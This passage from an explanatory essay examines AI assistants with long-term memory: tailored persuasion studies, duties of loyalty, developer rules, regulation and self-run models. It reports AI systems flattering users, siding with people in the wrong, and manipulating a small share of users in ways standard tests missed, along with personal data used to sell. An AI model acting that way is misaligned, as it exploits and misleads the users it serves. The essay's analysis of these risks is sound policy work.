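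Only some users rate conversations, and the study can't show how they would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into such behavior. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often answers were harmful. The company's usual training therefore neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it on this test.

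### How much does personal knowledge add to persuasion?

A seller who could use Daniel's memories might also write a better pitch. Akbulut and colleagues summarize two studies that seem to disagree about how much tailoring a message helps. In 2024 Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology, in marketing, political appeals and health campaigns. The tailored messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones, both in how persuasive people found them and in outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tailored political arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions in three ways. Tailoring had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training or its rhetorical strategy.

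In a third study, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Without these facts, it had no clear advantage.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages with untailored ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailoring with other ways to make a model more persuasive. Tailoring could reliably help but matter less than using a better model. The topics also differ. Matching a message to someone's personality may be enough to sell a product, but a political argument may depend more on its evidence, which is the same for everyone. People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, so studies that measure ratings may find larger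 effects than studies that measure changes in opinion.

The kind of information probably matters too. It is hard to tell from someone's age and party why they are hesitating. That may be why personalization made people much more likely to reconsider in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, where the AI used the context of their own decision, but made no reliable difference in Jiang and colleagues' debates. A model can also learn a person's objections during a long conversation, so a stored profile adds less.

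None of these studies tested what an assistant with years of memory could do, such as choosing when to pitch a product. A note that Daniel sleeps badly and shops at 2 a.m. may be worth more to a seller than anything about his personality.

Small effects can also be valuable to advertisers. Suppose a generic ad for supplements leads 20 people in 1,000 to buy and a tailored one leads 22. A researcher would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company that shows the tailored ad to 10 million people would make 20,000 extra sales. No single buyer could tell whether the tailoring had caused their purchase.

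### Loyalty, rules and limits

Doctors and lawyers learn secrets they could exploit. The law and their professions require them to act in the interests of the patient or client, and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law. Under a strict version of this duty, a company couldn't use its knowledge of a person's depression to sell them something they don't need, even if they had clicked "agree".

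Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its business depends on advertising to them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. This is a good reason to doubt that an ad-funded company could take on a duty of loyalty without changing its business. The duty would also be harder to define for a general assistant, which helps with everything from cooking to divorce, than for a doctor, whose fairly clear aim is the patient's health. A duty of loyalty would settle the conflict between Daniel and the seller, but not the one between what he wants tonight and what he will want in three months. Resolving that depends on his reflective preferences.

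Developers' own rules cover conversations in more detail. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they shouldn't pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to consider users' long-term wellbeing and not to be engaging in the way attention-seeking media are. It also lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for their customers, but not turn it against those customers. These rules can take effect faster than laws and cover cases regulators might not anticipate. But a company can rewrite its rules, and training may not produce the behavior they describe. Anthropic's own study found conversations that seem to break the spirit of its rules.

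In a 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues propose limiting personalization in three layers. Governments set restrictions that nobody can remove, companies add their own within those, and users adjust the assistant within what is left. Daniel could ask for a blunt or gentle assistant, for example, but not for one that encourages self-harm. The layers make it clear who decides what, but companies still have a great deal of freedom in the middle layer, which includes decisions about ads and memory.

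In 2025 some of the same researchers argued for "socioaffective alignment". As Sharma and colleagues summarize it, developers should account for the psychological ecosystem that an assistant and its user create together, rather than judge each answer alone. Telling Daniel he can always talk to the assistant may be kind on the first night but a problem on the hundredth, if he has stopped calling his friends. The idea describes the problem well, but developers would still need a way to measure whether a relationship is healthy, and the trials of memory and warmth followed people for a few weeks at most.

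### Should governments step in?

The EU's AI Act already bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm. Selling someone an unnecessary bottle of supplements probably wouldn't cause enough harm for the ban to apply. The GDPR gives people the right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, which would help Daniel more, but only if he used it.

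The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues for a lighter approach in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. Its main argument is that people have too many options to evaluate, so a tool that narrows them down helps people act on their own wishes. It draws on the psychologist Herbert Simon's observation that abundant information makes attention scarce. People can ignore a recommendation, just as a driver can ignore a suggested route. On this view, constant requests for permission reduce people's control by making useful tools tiresome.

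ITIF also points out that critics once warned that loyalty cards and radio tags in products would lead to mass surveillance, but most people came to accept these technologies. It concludes that governments should regulate harmful outcomes, "not memory, learning, or personalization itself", and it supports transparency, deletion and data portability.

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Most of these companies sell assistants, or services that depend on personal data. That is a reason to check ITIF's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

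The argument about choice is strongest for things people clearly want an assistant to remember, such as an allergy or a need for large print. It is weaker for a question like Daniel's, because he gets a single answer and can't see what it left out, while a driver can see the other roads on the map. ITIF also treats people's continued use of personalized services as evidence that the benefits outweigh their worries. That evidence is a revealed preference and has the same problems as Ines's thumbs-ups. ITIF says that AI personalization is becoming "assistive rather than merely promotional", although ChatGPT and Meta AI have both begun to use conversations for advertising.

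Regulators who target only harmful outcomes must also be able to detect them. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the harm affected 2% of users, and standard tests missed it. Regulators would need access to a company's training data and to its results for different kinds of users, which is more transparency than ITIF proposes. A narrower rule against using health memories for any ad would be easier to enforce, because an auditor could check what information the ad system receives.

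### Assistants that users run themselves

Daniel could avoid the advertisers by running an open model on his own computer. His memories would stay there, and no company would earn anything from keeping him in the conversation. He would have to maintain the software and keep backups, and he would probably get worse answers, because the strongest models are too large for a home computer. Very few people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey had tried anything like this.

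Daniel also wouldn't undo the model's training by running it himself. Zhang and colleagues tested six usable models that other researchers had trained for empathy and released publicly. Five of them sided more often than their original versions with people who were in the wrong and had asked for honesty. The cause is uncertain because these models differ from the originals in several ways. Still, Daniel could download a model like this, keep his conversations private, and get the flattery that someone else's simulated users had rewarded during training.

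Daniel could, however, write the memory himself. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a record of someone's values might be less likely to lead them away from those values, and that it could check in with them occasionally. If Daniel wrote one calm afternoon, "When I can't sleep, don't sell me anything, and ask whether I've told my doctor", that line would serve him better at 2 a.m. than a company's inferences about him. He can add it to ChatGPT's custom instructions, though it will help only if the model follows it.
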